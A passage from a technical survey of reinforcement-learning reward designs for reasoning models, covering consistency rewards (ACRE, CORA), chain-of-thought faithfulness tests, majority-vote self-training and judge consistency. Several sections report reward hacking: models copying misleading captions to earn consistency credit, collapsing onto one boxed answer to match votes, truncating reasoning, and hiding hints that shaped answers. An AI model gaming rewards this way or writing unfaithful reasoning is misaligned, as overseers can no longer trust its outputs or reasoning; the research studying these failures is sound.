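The last method sampled 16 answers per question and the plain GRPO run sampled four, which may explain part of its advantage. The task may also be a poor fit for GRPO-CARE, because the answer is a list of coordinates and the prompt forbids conclusions in the reasoning. A description such as "to the right and slightly upward" can support a path without making its exact coordinates much more likely. A likelihood bonus is more informative when the model chooses among a few options, as in SEED-Bench-R1, but the model can also state the answer early most easily on those questions.

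## ACRE and CORA: testing whether the answer follows from the reasoning

GRPO-CARE measures consistency by how likely the reasoning makes the answer. Two later methods use different checks. ACRE, introduced in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models*, shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question and has the model answer again from the same reasoning. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier to detect whether the reasoning and the answer agree. Both methods made responses more consistent and usually slightly more accurate, but neither tests whether the model used the written reasoning to reach its answer.

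### Four combinations of reasoning and answer

ACRE sorts responses by whether the reasoning is right and whether the answer is right. An accuracy reward depends only on the answer, so it handles responses badly when only one of the two is right.

| Reasoning | Answer | Accuracy reward | Effect in a group with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | Reinforces sound reasoning |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | Discourages sound reasoning |
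| Wrong | Right | 1 | Reinforces faulty reasoning |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Discourages faulty reasoning |

On the video benchmark MMVU, 18.4% of responses from Video-R1-7B had correct reasoning but a wrong answer, while only 2.5% had wrong reasoning but a correct answer. When the two disagreed, the mistake was usually in turning the model's conclusion into a choice.

Cao and colleagues found the opposite in their models. When the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the answer was more often correct than the conclusion of the reasoning. This may be because their models wrote weaker reasoning. Video-R1 was first fine-tuned on 165,000 worked examples, while Cao and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models without that step.

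### How ACRE uses shuffled options

The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. ACRE then shuffles the options, keeps the reasoning and the video or image, and has the model generate only a new answer. If the reasoning supports one option, the model should choose that option again under its new letter.

ACRE adds a bonus to the usual accuracy and format rewards. The bonus is 1 if both answers are correct, 0.9 if exactly one is correct, 0.3 if the model gives the same wrong answer twice, and 0 if it gives two different wrong answers.

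Suppose a cooking video comes with the question of what to do next, and the correct option is D, peel the potatoes. After the shuffle, peeling moves from D to B, boiling from A to C, and washing from C to D. The table shows four responses and omits the format reward because all four earn it.

| Reasoning | First answer | Second answer | Bonus | Total | Advantage | Advantage from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
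| The potatoes need peeling | D, peel | B, peel | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.02 | +1 |
| No good reason, but it names D | D, peel | D, wash | 0.9 | 1.9 | +0.88 | +1 |
| The potatoes need peeling | C, wash | B, peel | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.53 | −1 |
| The potatoes are ready to boil | A, boil | C, boil | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.38 | −1 |

ACRE roughly halves the penalty for the third response, which has good reasoning but ends with the wrong letter. It still reinforces the second response almost as strongly as accuracy alone would, because failing the shuffle lowers the reward by only 0.1 when the first answer is correct.

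That 0.1 matters more when every first answer in the group is correct. If only one of four responses then fails the shuffle, its advantage is −1.73. The recipe also adds 0.2 for a correct response of 320 to 512 tokens, so missing this length range lowers the reward by twice as much as failing the shuffle.

### What ACRE improved

The researchers started from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Video-R1's developers released. They trained it with either plain GRPO or ACRE on 9,200 questions, half about videos and half about images. All figures in the table are percentages.

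| Measure | Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | Plain GRPO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | VideoMME | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Accuracy | MMVU | 61.3 | 60.8 | 65.6 |
| Accuracy | TempCompass | 69.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Accuracy | MathVerse | 45.6 | 46.1 | 48.1 |
| Accuracy | MathVista | 68.0 | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Reasoning agrees with answer | MMVU | 82.3 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Reasoning agrees with answer | MathVista | 85.2 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
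| Same choice after shuffling | VideoMME | 12.5 | 25.6 | 29.6 |
| Same choice after shuffling | MMVU | 31.4 | 49.8 | 74.6 |
| Same choice after shuffling | TempCompass | 5.9 | 10.4 | 17.3 |

ACRE's average accuracy was 2.2 points higher than plain GRPO's on the video benchmarks and 1.5 points higher on the math ones. Most of the video gain comes from MMVU. The researchers also compared different bonus weights by their MMVU scores, so that gain is probably somewhat inflated, but even the worst weights they tried scored 62.9%, above plain GRPO. In a separate run with only video questions, ACRE beat plain GRPO by 1.5 points on MathVista and 1.2 on MathVerse, so the benefit carried over to math.

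OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. Human experts also checked 50 responses per benchmark. They found agreement in 90% of ACRE's responses on MathVista and 86% on MMVU, compared with 82% on both for plain GRPO. The fine-tuned model had also scored 86% on MMVU, so ACRE only recovered the consistency that GRPO had lost on that benchmark.

The shuffle scores are surprisingly low. A model picking at random from four options would choose the same option after the shuffle 25% of the time, but the fine-tuned model did so only 5.9% of the time on TempCompass. The researchers explain that its reasoning often ended by naming a letter, and the model repeated that letter even though it now belonged to a different option. The score therefore depends partly on wording, since a model could raise it by ending its reasoning with "peel the potatoes" instead of "D", without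 reasoning any better.

The comparison of weights also suggests that ACRE improves accuracy mainly by giving credit to responses whose first answer was wrong, rather than by penalizing correct answers with poor support. When the researchers raised the bonus for one correct answer from 0.9 to 1, a response with a correct first answer earned the same total whether or not it passed the shuffle. The MMVU score was still 64.5%, which preserved 3.7 of the 4.8 points gained over plain GRPO.

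Rewarding agreement on a wrong answer is harder to justify. Removing the 0.3 reward for it lowered the MMVU score to 64.3%, and raising the reward to 0.5 lowered the score to 62.9%. These differences are small enough that repeated runs might not show the same pattern.

### How CORA labels consistency

Cao and colleagues wanted a check that also works on open-ended questions. They trained four Qwen vision-language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with ordinary accuracy and format rewards. The training questions came from SAT (spatial relations), Math-40K (math with images) and PuzzleVQA (visual patterns). They collected about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of these runs.

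GPT-5 labeled each response by extracting the reasoning's conclusion and the final answer, then comparing the two. A response counted as consistent if they meant the same thing, and as inconsistent if they differed or if the reasoning reached no clear conclusion.

The gap between reasoning and answer did not close during training and often widened. It was smallest for spatial questions, which a model can often answer directly from the image, and larger for math and puzzles.

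The researchers then used about 90,000 labeled responses to train and test a classifier based on ModernBERT, a small text-encoding model. They framed the problem as natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. The first text is the question with the reasoning, and the second states the final answer. The classifier outputs a probability that the two are consistent. It doesn't receive the image, so it can't assess whether the reasoning describes the image correctly.

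On responses held back for testing, the classifier agreed with GPT-5 on 97.3% of puzzles, 89.2% of SAT questions and 81.0% of math problems. In math, it accepted about 24% of inconsistent responses and rejected about 14% of consistent ones, so many math responses get the wrong consistency reward.

### How CORA combines the rewards

CORA calculates separate advantages for the task reward (accuracy plus a small format reward) and the consistency reward, then adds them:

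$$A_i=\alpha\,\frac{r_{\text{task},i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{task}})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{\text{task}})}+\beta\,\frac{r_{\text{cons},i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{cons}})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{\text{cons}})}$$

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, $\alpha$ is 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5 for math and puzzles but 0.05 for SAT. The table compares this method, at $\beta=0.5$, to a plain sum of accuracy and consistency.

| Response | Consistency score | Separate advantages | Plain sum |
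|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, consistent | 0.95 | +1.50 | +1.41 |
| Correct, inconsistent | 0.05 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Wrong, consistent | 0.95 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| Wrong, inconsistent | 0.05 | −1.50 | −1.41 |

When the correctness and consistency rewards are simply added, consistency counts almost as much as correctness, so training favors a correct but inconsistent response only slightly over a wrong but consistent one. With a separate advantage for each reward, training clearly favors the correct response.

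As with DeepSeek's language reward, dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. In a group of four correct responses, one that scores 0.97 gets an advantage of −0.87 if the other three score 0.98.

The same division cancels any weight applied to the consistency reward beforehand. On SAT, the researchers turn this reward on after 200 steps with a weight of 0.3, halve the weight every 40 steps, and turn the reward off once the weight falls below 0.05. According to their formula, the gradual reduction has almost no effect, so the reward keeps its full influence for about 100 steps and then stops.

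### CORA's effect on accuracy and consistency

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent. The researchers tested the SAT-trained model on CVBench, the Math-40K-trained model on MathVision and MathVista, and the PuzzleVQA-trained model on the two puzzle benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, CORA | Inconsistency, GRPO | Inconsistency, CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 77.8 | 78.2 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
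| MathVision | 13.0 | 17.0 | 15.8 | 8.3 |
| MathVista | 67.9 | 69.3 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1 | 76.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3 | 31.8 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

Across four models and five benchmarks, inconsistency fell in 17 of 20 cases and accuracy rose in 15. The researchers see the two improvements as related, but better agreement between reasoning and answer can't explain the largest accuracy gain. Qwen2-VL-2B improved from 51.1% to 63.4% on PuzzleVQA while its inconsistency rate stayed at almost 100%.

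CORA had a larger effect on the accuracy reward when training on PuzzleVQA than on SAT, which the researchers attribute to puzzles depending more on intermediate reasoning. In benchmark tests of Qwen2-VL-7B, CORA reduced inconsistency on PuzzleVQA from 30.2% to 5.0% and raised accuracy by 5.0 points. On CVBench, after SAT training, inconsistency fell only from 9.6% to 8.6% and accuracy rose by 0.6 points.

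This explanation is plausible, but the training settings also favored puzzles. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the consistency advantage had ten times as much weight on PuzzleVQA as on SAT. It was also active from step 400 to the end of training on PuzzleVQA, but for about 100 steps on SAT. The classifier was more reliable on puzzles, and the puzzle responses were less consistent to begin with.

Sorting Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses by consistency and correctness gives a clearer picture of what changed. The figures are percentages of all responses.

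| Benchmark | Training | Consistent, correct | Consistent, wrong | Inconsistent, correct | Inconsistent, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PuzzleVQA | GRPO | 62.6 | 21.0 | 12.9 | 3.6 |
| PuzzleVQA | CORA | 73.6 | 22.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| MathVision | GRPO | 9.1 | 30.2 | 1.5 | 59.2 |
| MathVision | CORA | 15.5 | 53.8 | 1.0 | 29.8 |

On PuzzleVQA, the main change was that correct answers now had reasoning that agreed with them. On MathVision, the largest increase was in wrong answers that agreed with their reasoning.

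The MathVision shares also imply that about 61% of GRPO's responses were inconsistent, far more than the 15.8% in the previous table. The lower figure probably leaves out responses from which the researchers couldn't extract both reasoning and an answer. The math training capped responses at 512 tokens, so CORA may have raised accuracy partly by getting more responses to finish within that limit. Among consistent responses, accuracy fell from 27.2% to 26.4%.

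Two changes that increased consistency further also lowered accuracy. When the researchers added the rewards together instead of separating the advantages, inconsistency on CVBench fell to 1.2%, but accuracy fell to 76.1%, below plain GRPO. Replacing the classifier with GPT-4o-mini reduced inconsistency to 6.0% and accuracy to 75.3%. The share of consistent but wrong answers was 22.1%, compared with 19.0% under CORA.

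### Choosing between the two checks

ACRE is easier to set up because it needs no labels or second model. On 4,600 video questions, it increased training time by 24%, from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours. It works only for multiple-choice questions and is most useful when the model tends to favor particular answer letters.

CORA can handle open-ended answers, but someone first has to collect and label responses to train its classifier. The classifier then takes much less compute to run during reinforcement learning than a large judge model. Cao and colleagues trained it on responses from the same three datasets they used for reinforcement learning, so a new task may need new labels.

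A model can satisfy either check without reasoning better. For CORA, as for GRPO-CARE, stating the answer at the end of weak reasoning may be enough. For ACRE, the model can state the option's text, or ignore the reasoning and answer from the video both times.

### Consistency, correctness and cause

Consistency, correctness and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Consistency means that the answer follows from the reasoning text. Correctness means that the text is true and its steps are valid. Faithfulness, in its stricter sense, means that the text reflects how the model reached the answer, which requires that the text helped cause the answer.

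One of CORA's published successes illustrates the difference. The trained model has to identify which of five cube buildings can't be made from a given building by moving one cube. It writes that four look possible and that C does not, then answers C. The response is consistent and the answer is correct, but the model never examines where the cubes are in its reasoning, and it may have chosen C before writing any of it.

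Consistency rewards target the first property because it is the easiest to check. A judge needs only the reasoning and the answer, whereas checking the reasoning would require knowledge of the image or the mathematics. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026), which presents a method for reasoning about audio, uses a judge that rejects a response only if its conclusion contradicts its answer or its reasoning is cut off. The judge's prompt deliberately leaves out whether the answer is true. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) uses a stricter score that counts a correct answer only if the reasoning supports it, but false reasoning can still support a correct answer.

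ACRE keeps the reasoning text and changes the answer options, so a stable answer could come from the reasoning or directly from the video. To find out whether the text caused the answer, researchers have to change or remove the text and see whether the answer changes.

### Experiments that change the reasoning

No published experiment appears to have edited or removed the reasoning of models trained with ACRE or CORA to test whether that reasoning causes the answer. Several experiments from 2026 are similar but use other models or other consistency rewards.

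In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's response. To count as faithful, the model's responses had to be internally consistent both with and without the insertion, and the insertion had to change its reasoning or its answer. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the faithfulness rate from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Most failures across the 12 models in the main test were inconsistencies after the insertion, often because a model corrected the flaw without saying so. A low score can therefore partly reflect useful resistance to bad reasoning.

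A consistency reward may weaken that resistance. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a gated reward that gave credit for a correct answer only if a judge found the reasoning consistent with it. The reasoning and answers remained consistent when the researchers added misleading captions, but the models relied too heavily on the captions.

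The problem grew worse when training also included captions and opening lines of reasoning, some correct and some incorrect, and these runs often collapsed. In one test, a caption wrongly described carrot sticks as celery. A model trained on such captions without the consistency reward examined the image and answered carrot sticks. A model trained with both the captions and the reward copied the caption into its reasoning and answered celery. Zhao and colleagues suggest that copying had become an easy way to earn the reward whenever the added text was correct. In this test, the copied text probably did influence the answer, and made it wrong.

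The most direct evidence that a reward for the first property can strengthen the third comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They used two measures:

- **Sufficiency:** They delete the answer from the reasoning and have another model work it out, with and without the original question. The score is 1 if it gives the same answer both times.
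- **Causal importance:** They cut the reasoning off at different points and measure how much the probability of the model's original answer changes.

When Qwen2.5-3B was rewarded only for correct answers, causal importance fell on 19 of 40 tasks. Adding a reward for sufficiency generally raised causal importance too, without lowering accuracy. CORA rewards something close to sufficiency, but it requires the other model's answer to match the trained model's.

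In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later obtained a less encouraging result with Gemma-3-4B. They added hints to questions, such as a claim that a professor had given a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 18.8% of these cases for the model trained with accuracy and format rewards, and in 13.3% for the model also trained with the sufficiency reward.

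Both results can be right. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a false calculation that ends in the suggested number. The answer may depend on that calculation, in which case cutting the calculation short would change the answer. But the reader still wouldn't learn that the hint caused the calculation.

Other rewards target the third property. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains models to decide when to intervene, and it rewards a correct decision with 1.3 instead of 1 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. A model may learn to exploit this kind of test. Yu, Chen and colleagues rewarded causal importance, which they measured by cutting off the text. With this reward, responses averaged 316 tokens instead of 1,890, and only 30% of them explicitly derived the answer.

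Their alternative, CRoS, shuffles the reasoning steps and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Correct responses earn more reward when the drop is larger. The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model before training, so the score doesn't directly measure what caused the trained model's answer. Still, the trained model's rate of acknowledging hints rose to 34.0%, and its accuracy on five unfamiliar types of puzzles and games was 46.8%, compared with 41.8% when training used only accuracy and format rewards. The model also became more likely to go along with misleading hints and less likely to decline questions it couldn't answer.

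## Majority votes and judge models: rewarding agreement among a model's answers

ACRE and CORA check whether a response's answer fits its reasoning, while other consistency rewards compare several answers from the same model. A majority-vote reward favors the most common answer to a question, and a 2026 method for judge models favors logically consistent verdicts. A model can earn either reward with answers that are consistent but false.

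### How a vote becomes a label

Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Five responses give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. The majority answer, 12, becomes the label, and the five responses that match it get a reward of 1. The table compares the resulting advantages with those computed from a reference answer.

| Correct answer | Response | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the reference answer |
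|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| 12 | 15 or 9 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 15 | 12 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 15 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 15 | 9 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The vote gives the same rewards as a reference answer would if 12 is correct. But if the correct answer is 15, the vote makes both correct responses less likely, and 12 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that repeated updates drive the probability of the initial majority answer toward 1, whether or not it is correct. If that probability is now $p$ and the KL penalty has weight $\beta$, training to the optimum on the current label would raise it to:

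$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, a probability of 0.40 would rise to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real training moves only part of the way at each step. The proof also assumes that the same answer wins every vote, which is more likely with many samples and a clear lead.

### TTRL: training on the test questions

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, used this reward to train models on the test questions without the answers. For each question, the model samples 64 responses to vote on a label, and GRPO trains on 32 of them. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training.

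| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as it did when the researchers trained it on the same problems with the correct answers. Training on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so it learned more than the answers to particular questions.

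Some of the gain probably came from the model learning to finish its responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and wrote an average of 2,339 tokens on each, with a limit of 3,072. Its responses to the hardest problems were shorter, which suggests that the length came more from repetition than from difficulty with the mathematics. After training on the easiest problems, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. Its accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

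The AIME result is more surprising because only 37% of the majority-vote labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. A wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0 if it differs from the wrong label, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". These hits were frequent because the model's errors were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses.

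The 92% reward accuracy is only about five points higher than that of a rule that gives every response 0. The model answered about 13% of these problems correctly, so that rule would be right about 87% of the time, yet it would teach the model nothing. GRPO also magnifies the few rewards that are wrong. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and only two match. Scoring against a reference answer would give every response 0, and there would be no update. Under majority voting, the matching pair gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58.

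The way updates combine across questions may be a better explanation. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of rewards share a direction. If they don't, the errors may largely cancel, while updates that favor finished, careful solutions add up. An experiment by He and colleagues shows that training on errors can still help on other problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and the model began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Their reward was confidence rather than a vote, but like a vote, it strengthens what the model already prefers.

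### When agreement replaces correctness

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 responses per problem and tested it on separate competition problems. They used RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each response with the mean of the others. When they trained on the MATH dataset or on older AIME problems, the model's best accuracy matched that of a model trained with correct answers.

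On the harder DAPO collection of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance reached by training with correct answers. It then fell sharply while the majority-vote reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Training for more than two passes through MATH also led to collapse.

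A model that answers 0 to every question always matches the majority answer. It also can't recover by itself, because identical rewards make every advantage zero. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B did this at step 846 of training on science questions. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose for one problem and derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed in another, but boxed 0 both times. All the responses to each problem agreed, so each earned the full reward. A check for consistency between the reasoning and the final answer would have rejected both.

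He and colleagues tried to fix the problem by tuning the training settings. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with majority voting and four confidence rewards, varying the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses. The model eventually lost accuracy under nearly every setting. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Majority voting degraded more slowly than most of the confidence rewards, which could make a model repeat itself or cut its answers short.

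Their proof covers one problem at a time, so it doesn't explain why different problems end up with the same answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to coupling, in which an update on one problem changes the answers to others. Removing a direction shared across problems prevented collapse onto one answer, and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, in the full network, the instability moved to another shared pattern and accuracy still suffered.

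This account fits TTRL's stability on small test sets. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Shafayat and colleagues found that a model trained on them soon gave matching answers to nearly every problem, after which training stopped changing it. Accuracy remained high. With a large training set, the model keeps encountering problems on which its responses disagree, so the pressure toward a universal answer continues.

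Agreement among a model's answers is a poor measure of progress, even when training is stable. When *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, agreement rose much faster with rewards based on majority votes than with rewards based on correct answers, but without a matching gain in accuracy.

The simplest protection against collapse is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to locate the peak. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed collapse, even when they chose those problems without reference answers, by how strongly the model's answers agreed.

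They also tried using the untrained model's majority votes as labels and keeping those labels fixed throughout training. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Always answering 0 no longer works, because it earns a reward only on problems where the original vote was 0. *Spurious Rewards* used fixed labels of this kind for its 27.1-point gain on MATH-500. However, a wrong label stays wrong even if the model later learns to solve the problem.

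Other methods add evidence from outside the vote. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers across rephrased versions of a question, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check popular answers. Rephrasing tests whether an answer depends on the wording, but a model may make the same mistake on both versions. A tool's calculation provides more independent evidence.

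### Rewards that depend on the group

When the reward comes from a majority vote, it depends on the other responses in the group, so the same answer can receive 1 in one group and 0 in another. An accuracy reward gives a correct answer 1 regardless of the other responses. The advantage depends on the group in both cases, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that subtracting the mean then changes what GRPO optimizes. For a group of $K$ responses, and without division by the standard deviation, the expected update favors a response $y$ according to:

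$$\text{own}(y)-\frac{1}{K-1}\,\text{ext}(y)$$

Here $\text{own}(y)$ is the expected reward of $y$, and $\text{ext}(y)$ is the expected total reward of the other responses when $y$ is in their group. With an ordinary reward, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every response and has no effect. To maximize the group's total reward, $\text{ext}(y)$ should have a weight of +1. GRPO gives it a negative weight, which favors responses that lower the rewards of the others.

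Subtracting the group mean does the most damage to rewards for diversity. If two equally good responses differ, both earn the same diversity bonus, so subtracting the mean removes it. The bonus keeps none of its intended weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion questions, with two responses per question. Under GRPO, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected version, Team-GRPO, reduced the error to 0.08.

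They did not test majority votes, but their formula applies to a vote if ties break at random. The distortion is small in larger groups. If seven responses have split five to two, the same five earn the reward whatever the eighth response answers. The eighth affects the others' rewards only in a close vote. If the seven have split four to three and the eighth joins the three, the tie lowers the others' expected total from 4 to 3.5. Correcting the formula would not prevent collapse, because giving the same answer every time also maximizes the group's total.

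The result may matter more for GRPO-CARE, where a response that states its answer outright can make the other responses lose their consistency bonus. GRPO slightly favors the response for causing this loss.

### Consistency between a judge's verdicts

Fixed labels avoid this dependence and can also come from related questions. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) studies models that judge whether an AI's response breaks any of a set of rules. In one scenario, an AI tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 finds a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but no violation when given all 57 rules.

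A judge answers yes (1), unsure (½) or no (0) to the question of whether a scenario $s$ violates the rules. If breaking one rule breaks the set, the verdict on the whole set $C$ should equal the highest verdict on any single rule $c_i$. The judge is inconsistent when:

$$Y_C(s)\neq\max_{c_i\in C}Y_{c_i}(s)$$

Liao and colleagues tested six judges on 500 scenarios with a simplified version of the rules that OpenAI publishes for its models. They compared a plain prompt with one that required a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict. The table gives the percentage of inconsistent judgments before any training.

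| Judge | Plain prompt | Rule-by-rule prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 75.1 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8 | 47.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6 | 61.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6 | 40.0 |

The judges combined their listed verdicts almost perfectly. They were inconsistent because they judged individual rules more leniently when they saw the rules together. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules, from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

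Part of this growth could come from the separate verdicts being too strict. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 2% of separate checks, and the errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 68% of scenarios. Liao and colleagues repeated each judgment five times and found similar rates when they used the median verdicts, so random variation isn't the main cause. But taking the median doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too strict about a rule. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules, such as being concise, although judges also became more lenient about some safety rules.

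### Training the judge

Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B with GRPO to bring its overall verdicts into line with its separate ones. Before training, they asked the model about each rule twice and stored the answers. The consistency reward is the estimated probability that the overall verdict matches the highest of these separate verdicts:

$$r=\begin{cases}1-\prod_i P_i(\text{not yes}) & \text{if the verdict is yes}\\[4pt] \prod_i P_i(\text{not yes})-\prod_i P_i(\text{no}) & \text{if it is unsure}\\[4pt] \prod_i P_i(\text{no}) & \text{if it is no}\end{cases}$$

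$P_i$ is the share of the stored answers for rule $i$. Consider a set of three rules:

| Rule | Stored answers | Share not yes | Share no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no, no | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | no, unsure | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | yes, no | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An overall verdict of yes therefore earns 0.5, while unsure and no each earn 0.25.

The full reward adds 0.1 if the response lists a valid verdict for every rule exactly once, and another 0.3 if the overall verdict also agrees with this list. A validity gate multiplies the total by 0 for unusable responses, such as empty ones. The next table applies this reward to five responses about the same scenario.

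| Verdicts on rules 1, 2 and 3 | Overall verdict | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| no, no, yes | yes | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.90 |
| no, no, no | no | 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.65 |
| no, no, no | yes | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.60 |
| no, no, missing | yes | 0.50 |
| Empty response | None | 0 |

The judge receives the highest reward when it identifies the violation in both its list and its overall verdict. The recipe divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, so a small formatting difference in an otherwise uniform group does not produce a large advantage.

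The usual KL penalty would hold back the overall verdicts, which are what training is supposed to change. Liao and colleagues turned it off and added a penalty on the separate rule prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the set of token positions in one of the original model's responses about a single rule, $p_0$ is the original model, and $p_\theta$ is the model being trained. The penalty discourages the judge from becoming consistent by changing its verdicts on individual rules.

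On 500 held-out scenarios, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained judge changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its separate ones. It still used all three verdicts, and the average length of its reasoning about the full set grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens.

The same recipe also made Qwen3-8B much more consistent, but the model ended up answering yes to almost every question about the full set. The reward favors this when there are many rules. If ten rules each have one yes among their two stored answers, a verdict of yes earns 0.999. Fixed labels stop a model from settling on a universal answer of its own, but they can't prevent this shortcut if most labels are the same.

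These results don't show that either judge became more accurate, because Liao and colleagues measured only consistency and the rules come with no correct verdicts for the scenarios. They consider it equally valid to train the separate verdicts to match the overall one, which would make the judge more lenient. Choosing between the two training targets requires human verdicts or clearer rules. In another experiment, they kept Gemma fixed and had it revise the rules by adding priorities and exceptions. The two best revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of held-out scenarios consistent and 4.0% inconsistent, so some of the original disagreement probably came from the rules.

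## GDPO: what is lost when rewards are added together

Many of the recipes so far add their rewards into one total before GRPO calculates advantages. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this total hides which rewards a response earned. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalizes each reward separately before adding the results. In their experiments at NVIDIA, models trained this way followed format and length rules better and were usually more accurate. Later comparisons have had mixed results, and in one, GDPO left models less accurate than before training.

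### Different responses, same advantage

Suppose a model writes two responses to a question, and each can earn 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for correct tags. If the first earns nothing and the second earns only the tag point, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second response is also correct, the totals are 0 and 2. The gap has doubled, but so has the standard deviation, so the advantages are still −1 and +1, and the response that earned both points gets no more reinforcement than one that earned only the tag point. Totals of 1 and 2 also give advantages of −1 and +1. (Liu and colleagues report ±0.71 because they use the sample standard deviation.)

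A second problem is that different kinds of answers can earn the same total. A correct answer without tags and a wrong answer with tags both earn 1, so they have the same advantage in a group of any size. Giving accuracy a larger weight, as Magistral's recipe does, makes the totals differ, but DeepSeek-R1 weights the two rewards equally.
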